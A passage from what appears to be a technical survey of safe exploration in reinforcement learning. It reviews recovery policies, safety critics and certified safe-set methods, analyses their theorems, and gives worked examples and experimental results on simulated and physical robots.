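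The proof misses this because it bounds the expected cost of switching at a step fixed in advance. The robot switches when it falls, so the timing depends on bad luck and the bound doesn't apply. Assuming continuous dynamics and Gaussian noise does not help, since a car that repeatedly drives close to an edge in gusty wind has the same problem. The violation budget of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoids it by counting each risk against the robot even when nothing goes wrong. For the theorem to hold, SOOPER would need a similar record, or the noise would have to be too small to cause accidents of this kind. But the formula for $\lambda$ doesn't work for noise-free environments, because the penalty grows without limit as $\sigma$ approaches zero.

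### The regret theorem and the quality of the fallback

The second theorem bounds the regret over $N$ episodes, measured against the best policy $\pi_c^*$ that meets the budget:

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(J_r(\pi_c^*) - J_r(\bar\pi_n)\big) \le O\big(\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt N\big) .$$

Here $\bar\pi_n$ is the policy the agent runs in episode $n$, including any switch, and $\Gamma$ measures how much the agent can learn about the dynamics from the data. $\Gamma$ also grows with $N$, and the average loss per episode goes to zero only if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than $N^{1/7}$.

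The agent loses reward because the fallback would interrupt even the best policy while the model is uncertain, and because the agent plans with an imperfect model. Wendl and colleagues show that both losses are at most proportional to the uncertainty along the route the agent takes, and this uncertainty shrinks as the agent gathers data. The best policy must also stay strictly below the budget. The closer it comes to the budget, the more accurate the model has to be before the fallback stops interrupting it.

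This theorem assumes more about the fallback than the safety theorem does. From every state, the fallback's true expected cost must be no higher than that of the best policy. Suppose the best route for a car leads through a narrow gap at high speed, and the fallback always brakes hard, which would make the car skid into the side of the gap. The best policy gets through safely, but the agent may never enter the gap, however well it knows the road, because it could not switch safely once inside. Wendl and colleagues acknowledge this limit. In such cases, SOOPER converges to the best policy among those that allow a safe switch at every step.

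The proof also requires the fallback to choose its actions partly at random. The agent may not try an action that looks unsafe, so it has to learn about the action from what the fallback does. For this to work, the fallback must have some chance of taking a similar action. The bound therefore contains the constant

$$C = p_{\max}\,(2\pi\sigma_a^2)^{d_{\mathcal A}/2}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{D_{\mathcal A}^2}{2\sigma_a^2}\right),$$

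where $\sigma_a$ is the standard deviation of the fallback's randomness, $d_{\mathcal A}$ and $D_{\mathcal A}$ are the dimension and width of the action space, and $p_{\max}$ is the highest probability density that the best policy gives to any action. For a single control between −1 and 1 and $\sigma_a = 0.1$, the constant exceeds $10^{85}$. With $\sigma_a = 1$ it can be as low as about 9, but such a fallback acts almost at random. The theorem shows that the agent will eventually learn, but for a precise fallback it gives no useful estimate of how long that will take.

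### Simulated tasks and a real race car

Wendl and colleagues compared SOOPER with SAILR and with two standard methods for constrained problems. All four methods started from the same fallback policy. In most simulated tests, the researchers estimated costs and rewards by averaging over 128 runs, and they repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

| Task | How the researchers obtained the fallback | Result for SOOPER |
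|---|---|---|
| Five simulated control tasks | Simulator with different physics | Within budget in all five; earned at least as much as any rival that stayed within budget |
| Swinging up a pole, from camera images | Simulator with different physics | Within budget; near-optimal reward |
| Steering a robot around hazards | 2 million logged steps | Within budget; higher reward than all rivals |
| Real race car | Simulator | Within budget; about twice the fallback's reward |
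| Real race car | 25,000 logged steps | Within budget; near-optimal reward |

In the image task, the agent received three consecutive greyscale images of 64 by 64 pixels and planned with a compressed version of them. Another test added random disturbances of up to 0.25 to controls that range from −1 to 1. SOOPER stayed within budget in all five simulated control tasks, although the fallback policies were trained without such disturbances.

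A fallback that only brakes can be safe but is less useful for learning. In one experiment, researchers trained a fallback to steer a simulated robot to a goal, then halved the size of the goal. SOOPER used this fallback as a safety net and as the starting point for its exploring policy. SAILR began with the same exploring policy but braked whenever its test failed. It stayed within budget but learned more slowly than SOOPER. Two versions that learned the exploring policy from scratch failed to solve the task within 200 episodes, whichever fallback they used.

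The real race car was a small remote-controlled model that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The agent chose steering and throttle 60 times a second. At that rate, a car moving at 3 m/s covers only 5 cm between tests, but delays in the controls and position measurements add to the distance it needs to react. Over five random seeds, the trained policy earned roughly twice as much reward as the fallback from the simulator, and the average cost stayed within budget throughout learning. In the second version, the fallback came from about ten minutes of logged driving, and SOOPER again improved on it without exceeding the budget.

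The car could touch the tyres and still stay within budget. The cost of touching a tyre is the car's kinetic energy at that moment, so a bump at 1 m/s has a quarter of the cost of one at 2 m/s. Leaving the permitted area has a separate cost. Measuring the severity of a collision by kinetic energy is reasonable for a model car, and it gives the agent a reason to brake even when a collision is unavoidable. SAILR treats all collisions alike, so it gives the agent no such reason. But the average cost can stay below the budget despite an occasional hard crash, which a budget for a full-sized car near pedestrians would have to rule out.

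### What happens after the switch

Every reset starts a new episode with the full budget. If someone resets the delivery robot after every trip, a budget of 0.05 per episode allows the shortcut each time, despite the falls. Wendl and colleagues leave open how to guarantee a low probability of entering particular states, a kind of limit that would address such falls directly.

The budget also doesn't require the fallback to bring the agent back. A car that has braked in front of a wall incurs no further cost, so the fallback has succeeded even if the car cannot turn round. SOOPER therefore requires less of its fallback than Hans and colleagues do of their backup policy, which leads the system back to a safe state. In some later methods, the agent learns such a recovery policy from experience.

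Wendl and colleagues also leave open the problem of learning from a single run without resets. SOOPER's safety proof requires the fallback to keep control once it has taken over, so without a reset to end the episode, exploration would end at the first switch.

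## Learning a recovery policy

SOOPER and SAILR need a trusted fallback policy. Without one, the agent must learn from data how to recognise danger in time and how to return to safety. Learned recovery prevents many accidents in experiments, but there is rarely a proof that the recovery policy works from the states where the agent uses it.

### Learning to undo the task

Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) train two policies together in *Leave no Trace*. The forward policy learns the task from the usual reward. The reset policy learns to return the agent to its start state, and receives more reward the closer the agent gets. The two policies take turns, so ideally nobody has to return the agent by hand between attempts.

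The reset policy also provides a safety check. Its value $Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a)$ estimates the reward it would collect if the agent took action $a$ in state $s$ and then tried to return. Before each forward action, the agent checks whether

$$Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a) < Q_{\min} .$$

If so, it drops the action and hands control to the reset policy. With a reward of 1 for a successful return and no discounting, the value is the probability of getting back. The rule is then a learned counterpart of Moldovan and Abbeel's return condition, for problems too large for their planner. If the reset policy fails $N$ times in a row, the agent asks for a manual reset.

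In the simulated robot tasks, discounting makes the threshold harder to interpret. Reset rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.99, so values lie between 0 and 100, and the usual threshold is 10. Suppose the agent earns 1 for each step at the start state and 0 elsewhere. A return to the start state that is certain but takes 229 steps then has a value of 10, as does an immediate return with a probability of 10%. The threshold therefore rules out very slow returns, which the δ-safe condition allows, but it can accept very unlikely ones.

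The check reduced manual resets in every comparison that Eysenbach and colleagues describe in detail. In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut them by 78% without lengthening training. A robot arm pushing a puck matched the reward of standard training with half as many manual resets. A cheetah running on a cliff needed about a tenth as many and ended with a higher reward, since it spent less time at the bottom waiting for help. These figures are medians over the random seeds that solved the task, and all come from simulation.

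Eysenbach and colleagues estimate the reset value with 20 neural networks. A pessimistic agent aborts if any network gives a value below the threshold, and an optimistic agent aborts only if all of them do. In the grid world, only the optimistic agent explored efficiently, and the others failed to solve the task at higher thresholds. A pessimistic shield can similarly block the exploration that would correct it. In the robot tasks, the choice between these rules made little difference, but an agent with a single network failed to learn and still needed many manual resets.

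Practising the return can help with the task itself. In one test, the agent had to catch a ball in a cup. Without a reset policy, it kept the ball in the cup after catching it, so it got no further practice at catching and never learned to catch from below.

Eysenbach and colleagues point out that the method counts all manual resets equally, even though breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach. And if the robot breaks the glass but can still return to its start state, a reset reward based only on the robot's position does not penalize the damage.

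### A critic that predicts violations

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, have the agent learn about listed dangers instead. They consider a full return to the start often impractical, so their recovery policy only has to reach a nearby state that is safe enough. The agent receives a signal $c_t$, which is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 otherwise. From this signal it trains a safety critic, a neural network that estimates the discounted probability of a future violation:

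$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t) = c_t + (1-c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big].$$

The task policy is trained to maximise reward without accounting for risk. If its proposed action has $Q_{\text{risk}} > \varepsilon_{\text{risk}}$, the recovery policy chooses the action instead. The recovery policy learns to minimise the critic's risk estimate, either directly or by planning with a learned model. The task policy regains control as soon as it proposes an action with $Q_{\text{risk}} \le \varepsilon_{\text{risk}}$.

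The task policy has to learn that proposing dangerous actions doesn't help it complete the task. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore record each step as if the agent had taken the proposed action, even when the recovery policy chose another. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed the task.

The critic and the recovery policy learn from recorded violations before the agent attempts the task. Thananjeyan and colleagues produced most of these violations deliberately by steering the agent into the nearest obstacle. They later measured the percentage of new violations that occurred while the recovery policy was already in control, separately for direct recovery and recovery by planning.

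| Task | Recorded steps | Unsafe states among them | New violations with recovery already active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 | 83% / 86% |
| Maze, from camera images | 20,000 | 3,466 | 72% / 58% |
| Lifting a block out of a group | 20,000 | 363 | 95% / 98% |
| The same, with a moving obstacle | 20,000 | 896 | 55% / 27% |
| Surgical robot avoiding obstacles | 6,000 | 649 | 0% / not tested |

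The main measure was the number of completed tasks divided by the number of violations, with 1 added to each. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method in simulation. In the physical test, a da Vinci surgical robot had to use camera images to bring its instrument within 2 mm of a target without touching printed obstacles. Recovery RL scored about three times as high as the best alternative there, over three runs per method. Extra successes can offset extra violations in this ratio, so an agent with 200 successes and 20 violations scores slightly higher than one with 100 and 10.

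### Warnings that come too late

In the mazes and in the task with only stationary blocks, the critic usually flagged the danger, but the recovery policy failed to prevent the violation. Thananjeyan and colleagues find this encouraging because the agent could call a human when the critic flags danger. But they also note that a late warning counts as a failure of the recovery policy, and a human called too late would fail as well.

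The discount factor affects how early the alarm comes. On the surgical robot, $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ was 0.55 and $\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}$ was 0.05. A certain collision $k$ steps ahead has an estimated risk of $0.55^k$, which exceeds 0.05 only if the collision is at most five steps away. Suppose the car approaching a wall at 20 m/s on a wet road used these settings, with a perfect critic and a recovery policy that brakes fully. The last point at which the car can still stop is 45 m from the wall. Driving on from there leads to a crash more than six steps later, so the action is allowed. The alarm comes at 35 m, and the car hits the wall at 7.1 m/s even though the recovery policy brakes fully from that point.

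A short horizon suits an arm that can stop almost at once, but on the surgical robot the critic missed every violation. A larger discount factor would generally give earlier warnings, but Thananjeyan and colleagues found that if it is too large, the critic's estimates are high across most of the state space and no longer separate safe states from unsafe ones.

### Overestimating danger on purpose

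A critic's errors matter most when it underestimates the risk. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, therefore train it to err on the high side. Let $\mathcal D$ be the recorded data, $\pi$ the current policy, and $y$ the usual training target, computed from the failure signal and the critic's estimate for the next state. The critic minimises

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}[Q_C(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D,\,a\sim\pi}[Q_C(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\big[(Q_C(s,a)-y)^2\big].$$

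The bracket after $\alpha$ raises the estimate for actions the current policy favours and lowers it for actions common in the data. If the critic can take any value for each state and action, the minimum is

$$Q_C(s,a) = y + \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\mu(a\mid s)} - 1\right),$$

where $\mu(a\mid s)$ is the share of recorded visits to $s$ in which the agent took $a$.

Suppose the delivery robot took the shortcut on 10% of its recorded trips and the main road on 90%, and its new policy would take the shortcut on 20%. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the value used in the experiments, the shortcut's estimated risk rises by 0.5 and the main road's falls by about 0.06. The average estimate over the new policy's choices rises, but the estimate for the main road is now too low. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision (2021)* states more generally that the method is conservative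 in expectation, with no guarantee for each state. The correction also vanishes once the policy takes the shortcut as often as the robot did in the recorded trips. If the robot has had no falls by then, it estimates the risk as zero.

The method has no recovery policy. The agent draws actions from its task policy until one has an estimated risk of at most

$$\epsilon = (1-\gamma)(\chi - \hat V_C),$$

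where $\chi$ is the permitted failure rate per episode and $\hat V_C$ is the rate in the previous batch of episodes. If 100 draws produce no such action, it takes the one with the lowest estimate. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\chi = 0.03$, the threshold is at most 0.0003. It turns negative once more than 3% of episodes fail, and then no action can pass.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks, including pushing a block without toppling it and teaching a four-legged robot to walk. Failure rates were up to 50% lower than with earlier methods, with similar or better task performance. Even with $\chi = 0$, the method had "quite a few failures", mostly early on, while the critic was still inaccurate. The average failure rate fell below the permitted level after about 500 episodes.

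They also prove an upper bound on each new policy's failure probability:

$$\chi + \zeta + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_C\sqrt{2\delta}}{1-\gamma} - \Delta\right).$$

Here $\zeta$ is the sampling error, $\Delta$ is the average overestimation, $\delta$ limits how much the policy may change in one update, and $\epsilon_C$ measures how much the new policy's actions can alter the risk. With the published settings $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$ and the paper's worst-case value $\epsilon_C = 2$, the fraction inside the bracket is about 28. The average overestimation would have to be equally large to cancel it, but it cannot exceed 2 because the critic's output cannot exceed 1. The bound could be informative if $\epsilon_C$ were much smaller, but nobody can calculate it before the update. The evidence that the method reduces failures is therefore experimental.

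Another of their theorems limits total failures over $T$ steps to the order of $\sqrt T$ if the permitted failure rate shrinks over time, so failures become rarer but may never stop.

### Where the examples of failure come from

A safety critic cannot learn to predict risk from data that contains no failures, because if $c_t$ is 0 in every record, an estimate of zero risk everywhere fits the data perfectly. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for their reset policy, which cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until the agent has visited that state or a similar one and needed a manual reset. The training data must therefore include failures that were staged, simulated or accidental.

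Staged failures work well as training data if they do little harm. When Thananjeyan and colleagues removed the training on recorded violations, performance in the block-lifting task dropped sharply, whereas stopping all later updates to the critic and recovery policy reduced it much less. The agent still did well with 1,000 recorded steps instead of 20,000, which would include only about 18 unsafe states if the proportion stayed the same. The surgical robot's 649 unsafe states came from driving an instrument into printed obstacles, but nobody could collect such a dataset for a car among pedestrians.

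Failures in a simulator do no damage, but a critic trained there learns only the hazards that the simulator includes. *Learning to be Safe* (2020) introduced SQRL, which trains a safety critic on one task before the agent starts another. In one simulated environment, the agent fell on only 1% of attempts while learning, and SQRL was the only method tested there that stayed safe during learning. This experiment did not test transfer from a simulator to a physical machine.

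Overestimating risk makes an agent wary of actions it has rarely taken, even without examples of failure. But it doesn't identify which of those actions are dangerous, and the agent has to try some of them to learn anything new.

### Counting the falls

Recent experiments show how much depends on the quality of the recovery policy. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots to walk and run. A recovery policy, trained beforehand to stand and regain balance, took over whenever the robot strayed too far from an upright posture. Their algorithm excludes the recovery policy's steps when it calculates how to improve the task policy's choices. Separately, the task policy learns to imitate recovery actions, but only those from successful recoveries.

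The table gives the average number of falls over all of training, across ten random seeds. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a standard learning algorithm, and CPO and PPO-Lagrangian are standard methods for constrained problems.

| Method | Cheetah | Ant | Go1 four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without recovery | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
| Recovery with relabelled actions | 1,298 | 51,987 | 1,753 |
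| CPO | 17 | 838 | 37,364 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 9 | 3,586 | 12,859 |
| SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 830 |

The method in the second row combines Recovery RL's relabelling with SafeExplorer's trigger and recovery policy, so it does not test a learned critic. On the ant, it produced more falls than no recovery. The ant's recovery policy succeeded in only 70% to 91% of replayed attempts, compared with 97% to 100% for the other two robots, and agents that relied on it kept returning to the states it could not handle. In another test, on a two-legged walker, poor recovery policies led to about three times as many falls as plain PPO. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend measuring a recovery policy's success rate before any task training begins. Even at a 97% success rate, there is about a 50% chance of at least one fall in 23 independent calls.

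The constrained methods did not reliably stay within their limits either. CPO's limit was 0.05 falls per episode, but it ended up at 0.96 on the Go1.

Counting falls from training the recovery policy shrinks SafeExplorer's advantage over PPO. Without them, PPO fell 255, 43 and 21 times as often as SafeExplorer on the three robots. Including them reduces these ratios to 21.3, 2.0 and 2.8, which implies roughly 170, 18,000 and 5,400 falls before the task began. These falls are harmless in a simulator, and several tasks can share one recovery policy, but on hardware they could damage the robots.

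### An arm that also checks its own uncertainty

*SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) trains its recovery policy on 200 human demonstrations, so the policy doesn't have to learn from accidents. In each demonstration, a person steered a robot arm by remote control from a near-failure back to safety. The safety critic estimates both the risk of an action and its own epistemic uncertainty, and the recovery policy takes over if either is too high. The critic still needed failures to learn from, and Shithil and Liu used 50 failed and 50 successful attempts to set the two thresholds.

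The physical task was to plug in a USB connector without pressing too hard or entering forbidden areas around a motherboard. Each method was trained in three separate three-hour sessions.

| Method | Unsafe events per session | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No recovery | 56 | 71% |
| Recovery triggered by an ordinary safety critic | 35 | 68% |
| SEVI, triggered by risk alone | 32 | 66% |
| SEVI, triggered by risk or uncertainty | 15 | 83% |

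All three recovery methods used the same recovery policy, so the uncertainty check accounts for most of the gain over the ordinary critic. There were still fifteen events per session, or one every twelve minutes. When the researchers added distracting objects or rearranged the cable, the critic detected only 57% of unsafe attempts, down from 82% in familiar conditions.

Unfamiliar situations are also difficult for the recovery policy. High uncertainty means that the critic's training data included little like the current state and action, and the demonstrations may not cover them either. The recovery policy learns to reduce the estimated risk without accounting for uncertainty. Shithil and Liu give no guarantee against violations, and they report that control can switch back and forth repeatedly near a failure early in training.

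### Violations hidden by final scores

A method can finish training within its safety limit after exceeding it for much of training. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, measures how far a method's cost exceeds its budget on average during training. On a simulated humanoid task, every method tested except FOCOPS went over budget while learning, although all were within it at the end. P3O had the highest average learning efficiency but also the largest violations on seven of the eight tasks. On the humanoid task, its average excess was larger than the budget itself.

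*CSPO* (2026) reports how often a method is over budget and how quickly it recovers, but it measures violation frequency only after the first 30% of training. This leaves out the most important period for safe exploration, because the agent has the least experience then.

### What the proofs leave out

Thananjeyan and colleagues leave formal guarantees to future work. They argue informally that the agent stays away from danger if the critic is correct and the recovery policy lowers the risk, but both conditions fail in the experiments. SafeExplorer has theorems about how accurately the algorithm estimates the direction of improvement, but none bounds the number of falls.

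*RECREG* (2026) comes closer to a guarantee for learned recovery. In Recovery RL, the critic evaluates the task and recovery policies together, so its estimate changes whenever either policy does. *RECREG* lets the task policy act only in states from which the backup policy alone is safe enough. It proves that the agent then meets the safety constraint, provided that the backup policy is already safe enough from every initial state. Wendl and colleagues make a similar assumption about a policy they are given, but in *RECREG* the assumption must hold while the agent is still learning the backup policy. As the backup policy improves, it becomes safe enough from more states, so the task policy can explore more widely.

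## Extending the set of states and policies known to be safe

*RECREG* widens exploration indirectly, by improving a backup policy, whereas other methods directly enlarge a set of states or policies certified as safe. In these methods, the agent starts with a few states or policies already shown to be safe and assumes some regularity, for example that neighbouring states are about equally dangerous. It uses this assumption to work out which other states or policies must also be safe, and tries only those. The new data may let it enlarge the set again. The agent can judge states it has never visited, which RCRL's separate Dirichlet beliefs do not allow, and it needs no examples of failure, but its judgments are reliable only if the assumption is true.

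### SafeMDP

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) introduced SafeMDP, an algorithm for an agent that knows exactly where each action leads but not which states are dangerous. Every state $s$ has an unknown safety value $r(s)$, and the agent must never visit a state whose value is below a threshold $h$. The agent can take a noisy measurement of the safety value in each state it visits.

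A Gaussian process turns the measurements into an estimate $\mu_t(s)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_t(s)$ for every state. With high probability, the true value lies within $\sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma_t(s)$ of the estimate, where $\beta_t$ sets the width of the margin. The algorithm keeps the best lower bound it has found so far, $l_t(s)$, and uses it to find the states whose safety value must be high enough:

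$$S_t = \{\, s : l_t(s') - L\,d(s,s') \ge h \ \text{ for some } s' \in \hat S_{t-1} \,\}.$$

Here $d$ is the distance between two states, and $L$ is a Lipschitz constant, the most that the safety value can change per unit of distance. $\hat S_{t-1}$ is the set of states that the agent was allowed to visit before this update. A state from $S_t$ enters the new set $\hat S_t$ only if it passes two more tests:

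- A single action leads to it from a state in $\hat S_{t-1}$.
- From it, some path leads back to $\hat S_{t-1}$ through states in $S_t$ only.

The agent then looks for expanders, which are states in $\hat S_t$ where a good enough measurement would certify at least one new state. It travels by the shortest safe path to the expander with the widest confidence interval and takes a measurement there. It stops when no expanders are left or it knows all their values to within a chosen accuracy $\epsilon$.

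### Five cells by hand

Suppose five cells, A to E, lie in a row one metre apart. A robot can move freely between A, B and C. From C it can drop off a ledge into D, but it cannot climb back. The only way out of D leads to E, and a one-way ramp leads from E to A. The threshold is 0, the safety value changes by at most 2 per metre, and at the start the robot knows only that A is safe. For simplicity, each measurement gives information only about the cell where the robot takes it.

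| Step | Lower bound there | Cells with a high enough value | Cells the robot may visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure A | 3 | A, B | A, B |
| Measure B | 2.5 | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| Measure C | 3 | A, B, C, D | A, B, C |
| Measure C several more times | 4.2 | A, B, C, D, E | A, B, C, D |
| Update again | 4.2 | A, B, C, D, E | A, B, C, D, E |

After the first measurement of C, cell D has a safety value of at least $3 - 2 = 1$. But the robot could leave D only through E, whose lower bound is $3 - 4 = -1$, so the robot still may not enter D. An algorithm without the return test would let the robot drop into D, where it could only move into a cell that might be dangerous.

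The robot cannot measure D, so its evidence about E must come from C, two metres away. More measurements raise the lower bound on C towards the true value, and once the bound passes 4, E is certified. D then has a safe way out, so it opens, and E opens one update later. But if the true value of C were 3.9, D and E would stay closed forever, no matter how safe they were.

### What "completely explores" covers

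Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent never visits a state below the threshold and completely explores the safely reachable region after a finite number of measurements. They define that region as the set reached by an agent that knows the safety value of every state in its set to within $\epsilon$ and applies the three tests until the set stops growing. SafeMDP's final set contains every state this agent would certify, and only states that an agent with perfect measurements would certify. What counts as complete exploration therefore depends on the starting set and on $L$. If C has a value of 3.9, for example, the robot's exploration counts as complete after three cells.

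The theorem also relies on known, deterministic transitions. With these, the agent is certain to get back, in no more steps than there are safe states, so a case like the twenty-step bank with its slips cannot occur. Because transitions are known, SafeMDP can also assess danger separately from where moves lead, so it needs less computation than Moldovan and Abbeel's method.

In a test, a simulated rover explored a 120-by-70-metre area of Martian terrain, divided into one-metre squares. It could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, and the researchers set the safety limit at 25. A slope can be safe to descend but too steep to climb, so each move had its own safety value. SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 iterations without attempting an unsafe move. Without the return test, the rover soon reached a place with no safe way to its next target. When the rover planned returns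 but ignored the safety values, it crossed the edge of a crater and attempted an unsafe move. A version without expanders stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area.

The test used looser settings than the theorem requires. Turchetta and colleagues fixed $\beta_t$ at 2. The theorem's formula for $\beta_t$ includes $300\,\gamma_t\log^3(t/\delta)$, where $\gamma_t$ is the most that can be learned from $t$ measurements, and for $\delta = 0.1$ the factor in front of $\gamma_t$ is already about 3,700 at the first measurement. They also certified moves directly from the Gaussian process and used $L$ only to find expanders. The result therefore supports the algorithm's design more than it supports the theorem.

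### Practising where a mistake does no harm

Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, drop the requirement that the agent know its transitions. Their example is a tightrope walker who has to cross between two tall buildings and first practises on a rope a few feet off the ground. The agent in their algorithm, Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE), receives a function $\alpha$ that matches the possible results of one action with those of another. It also receives a number $\Delta$ that limits how far their probabilities differ:

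$$\sum_{s'} \big|\,P(s'\mid s,a) - P(\alpha(s')\mid \tilde s,\tilde a)\,\big| \le \Delta .$$

If the two ropes behave identically, $\Delta = 0$, and everything the agent learns about a step on the low rope also holds for the same step on the high one.

The agent knows which actions are immediately dangerous, but not which seemingly harmless actions lead to a state where every action is dangerous. So before it takes a new action, it must know every state the action could lead to and have a way back from each. A finite number of trials can't rule out arbitrarily rare outcomes, so Roderick and colleagues assume that every possible outcome has probability at least $\tau$, where $\tau$ is known.

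Suppose the delivery robot can practice on a copy of the shortcut with a net over the pit, and $\tau = 0.02$. If a fall is possible, the chance of seeing none in 228 practice trips is at most 1%. A single fall into the net would permanently rule out the real shortcut, because ASE requires the agent to return to its starting set with probability 1.

ASE also practises only what the task requires. The agent plans optimistically for reward and follows the plan if it has certified every action in it. Otherwise, it practises actions analogous to the ones the plan needs at the edge of its safe set. In the two test environments, a grid of islands and a platform game, ASE never reached an unsafe state. An optimistic algorithm without safety checks reached an average of 85 unsafe states in the first and 83 in the second, and R-max reached 5,016 and 542.

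With probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs. The number of steps on which it does noticeably worse than the best safe policy is bounded by a polynomial in the size of the problem. The proof needs strong assumptions to combine these two results. Each uncertified action on a return path must have a close analogue inside the current safe set. Travel within any safe set must also take a number of steps that grows at most polynomially with its size, which excludes the slippery bank, where the climb takes about twice as long for each added step. (The paper gives an evenly balanced random walk as another exception, but such a walk covers $n$ steps in about $n^2$ moves, so it meets the assumption.)

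### Plans that must end in a safe set

A drone or racing car can be in infinitely many states, so an agent cannot list the ones it has certified. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) certify whole plans instead. The agent starts in a known safe set, where it has a policy that keeps it there under every plausible model. It may leave only with a plan of $H$ steps that satisfies all constraints along the way and ends in the safe set, under every plausible model and every disturbance within a known bound.

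Among these plans, the agent picks one that would visit a poorly understood state under at least one plausible model. If it reaches that state, it collects data there. Because its dynamics are uncertain, it may instead end up far from the predicted position. In that case, the model was wrong somewhere along the way, and the data from the trip help correct it.

This argument needs a limit on how far a good model can be off. If the model's error per step is at most $\epsilon_c$ and the disturbance at most $\tilde\eta$, the positions after $h$ steps differ by at most

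$$(\epsilon_c+\tilde\eta)\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{h-1}),$$

where $L$ limits how much the dynamics can enlarge a small difference in one step. With errors of 1 cm, disturbances of 0.5 cm and $L = 1.1$, the limit is about 24 cm after ten steps, so a larger deviation proves that the model needs correcting. After 50 steps it is over 17 metres, and hardly any deviation would prove anything. The method therefore works best with short plans or with dynamics that don't enlarge errors.

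Prajapat and colleagues prove that the agent satisfies the constraints at all times with probability at least $1-\delta$, and that exploration ends after a finite number of rounds. The agent needs no resets. In a second version of the algorithm, which aims for reward, the agent replans from its current position after each measurement instead of returning to the safe set, and only has to keep a certified way back available. However, the agent must be able to steer from any state in the safe set to any other within a fixed time, under every plausible model, so someone has to find such a set first.

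### Certifying policies by their expected cost

The remaining methods enlarge a set of policies, and they count a policy as safe if its expected cost per episode stays within a budget. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, apply this idea to continuous control. ActSafe begins with at least one policy that meets the budget $d$. It computes the cost $P_n(\pi')$ of a certified policy $\pi'$ under the least favourable plausible model, and certifies another policy $\pi$ if

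$$P_n(\pi') + D(\pi,\pi') \le d .$$

$D$ is an upper bound on the difference between the two policies' expected costs. It depends on how far apart their actions are, on the Lipschitz constants of the cost and the dynamics, and on the noise. In the first phase, the agent repeatedly runs whichever certified policy has the most uncertain results. This makes the model more accurate and lowers the worst-case costs, which allows new policies into the set. In the second phase, the agent maximises reward within the set. SOOPER combines the two phases.

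The theorem guarantees that every episode's policy meets the budget with probability at least $1-\delta$, and that the final policy is nearly the best in the region ActSafe can reach. But the rule is extremely cautious. Suppose episodes last 50 steps, each step costs at most 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the dynamics have a Lipschitz constant of 1. If two policies' actions differ by just 0.001 at every step, $D$ is at least 25, half the highest possible cost. Doubling the length of an episode also multiplies the number of episodes in the bound by at least 64.

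In their experiments, As and colleagues therefore leave out the distance and check whether a policy meets the budget under every plausible model. With Gaussian processes, the algorithm learned a model of a pendulum and of a pole on a cart without incurring any cost, whereas a version that relied only on its best estimate of the model was unsafe. For robots that act on camera images, they replaced the Gaussian process with several neural networks. Networks with random initial weights can't predict danger, so the agent first collected 200,000 steps of data without any penalty for unsafe behaviour. It then exceeded the budget much less than the other methods tested. The guarantee doesn't cover those first 200,000 steps, which for a physical robot would have to be collected where unsafe behaviour does no harm.

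### Starting from a strictly safe policy

For finite MDPs, Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, start from a baseline whose expected cost $\bar C_b$ is known and strictly below the budget $\bar C$. The difference $\bar C - \bar C_b$ is the slack. DOPE estimates the cost of each action and adds a penalty for everything it does not yet know:

$$\bar c(s,a) = \hat c(s,a) + \beta^{c}(s,a) + H\,\beta^{P}(s,a) .$$

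Here $\beta^c$ is the uncertainty about the cost, and $\beta^P$ is the uncertainty about where the action leads. $\beta^P$ is multiplied by $H$ because an error in the estimated transition can affect the cost of all $H$ steps in the episode. At first the penalties are so large that no policy appears to meet the budget, and the agent runs the baseline.

The slack determines how long the agent must follow the baseline. Suppose the budget is 2. A baseline with a cost of 1 passes DOPE's own test once the penalties along its route add up to 1 or less. A baseline with a cost of 1.9 passes only once they add up to 0.1 or less, which takes about a hundred times as much data because the penalties shrink roughly with the square root of the number of visits. A baseline with a cost of exactly 2 would never pass. The agent needs slack because the first new policies it tries have uncertain costs and must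 still fit within the budget.

Once some policies pass, DOPE chooses among them optimistically. It assumes the most favourable plausible transitions and adds a bonus for rarely tried actions. An earlier algorithm, OptPess-LP, had only the bonus, and when Bura and colleagues implemented it, it ran the baseline for long stretches. Other algorithms without a pessimistic cost explore freely, but their total excess cost can grow like $\sqrt K$ over $K$ episodes. With high probability, DOPE has no excess cost in any episode, and its regret is at most of the order

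$$\frac{H^3}{\bar C-\bar C_b}\,S\sqrt{AK} .$$

### Mixing the baseline with an uncertain policy

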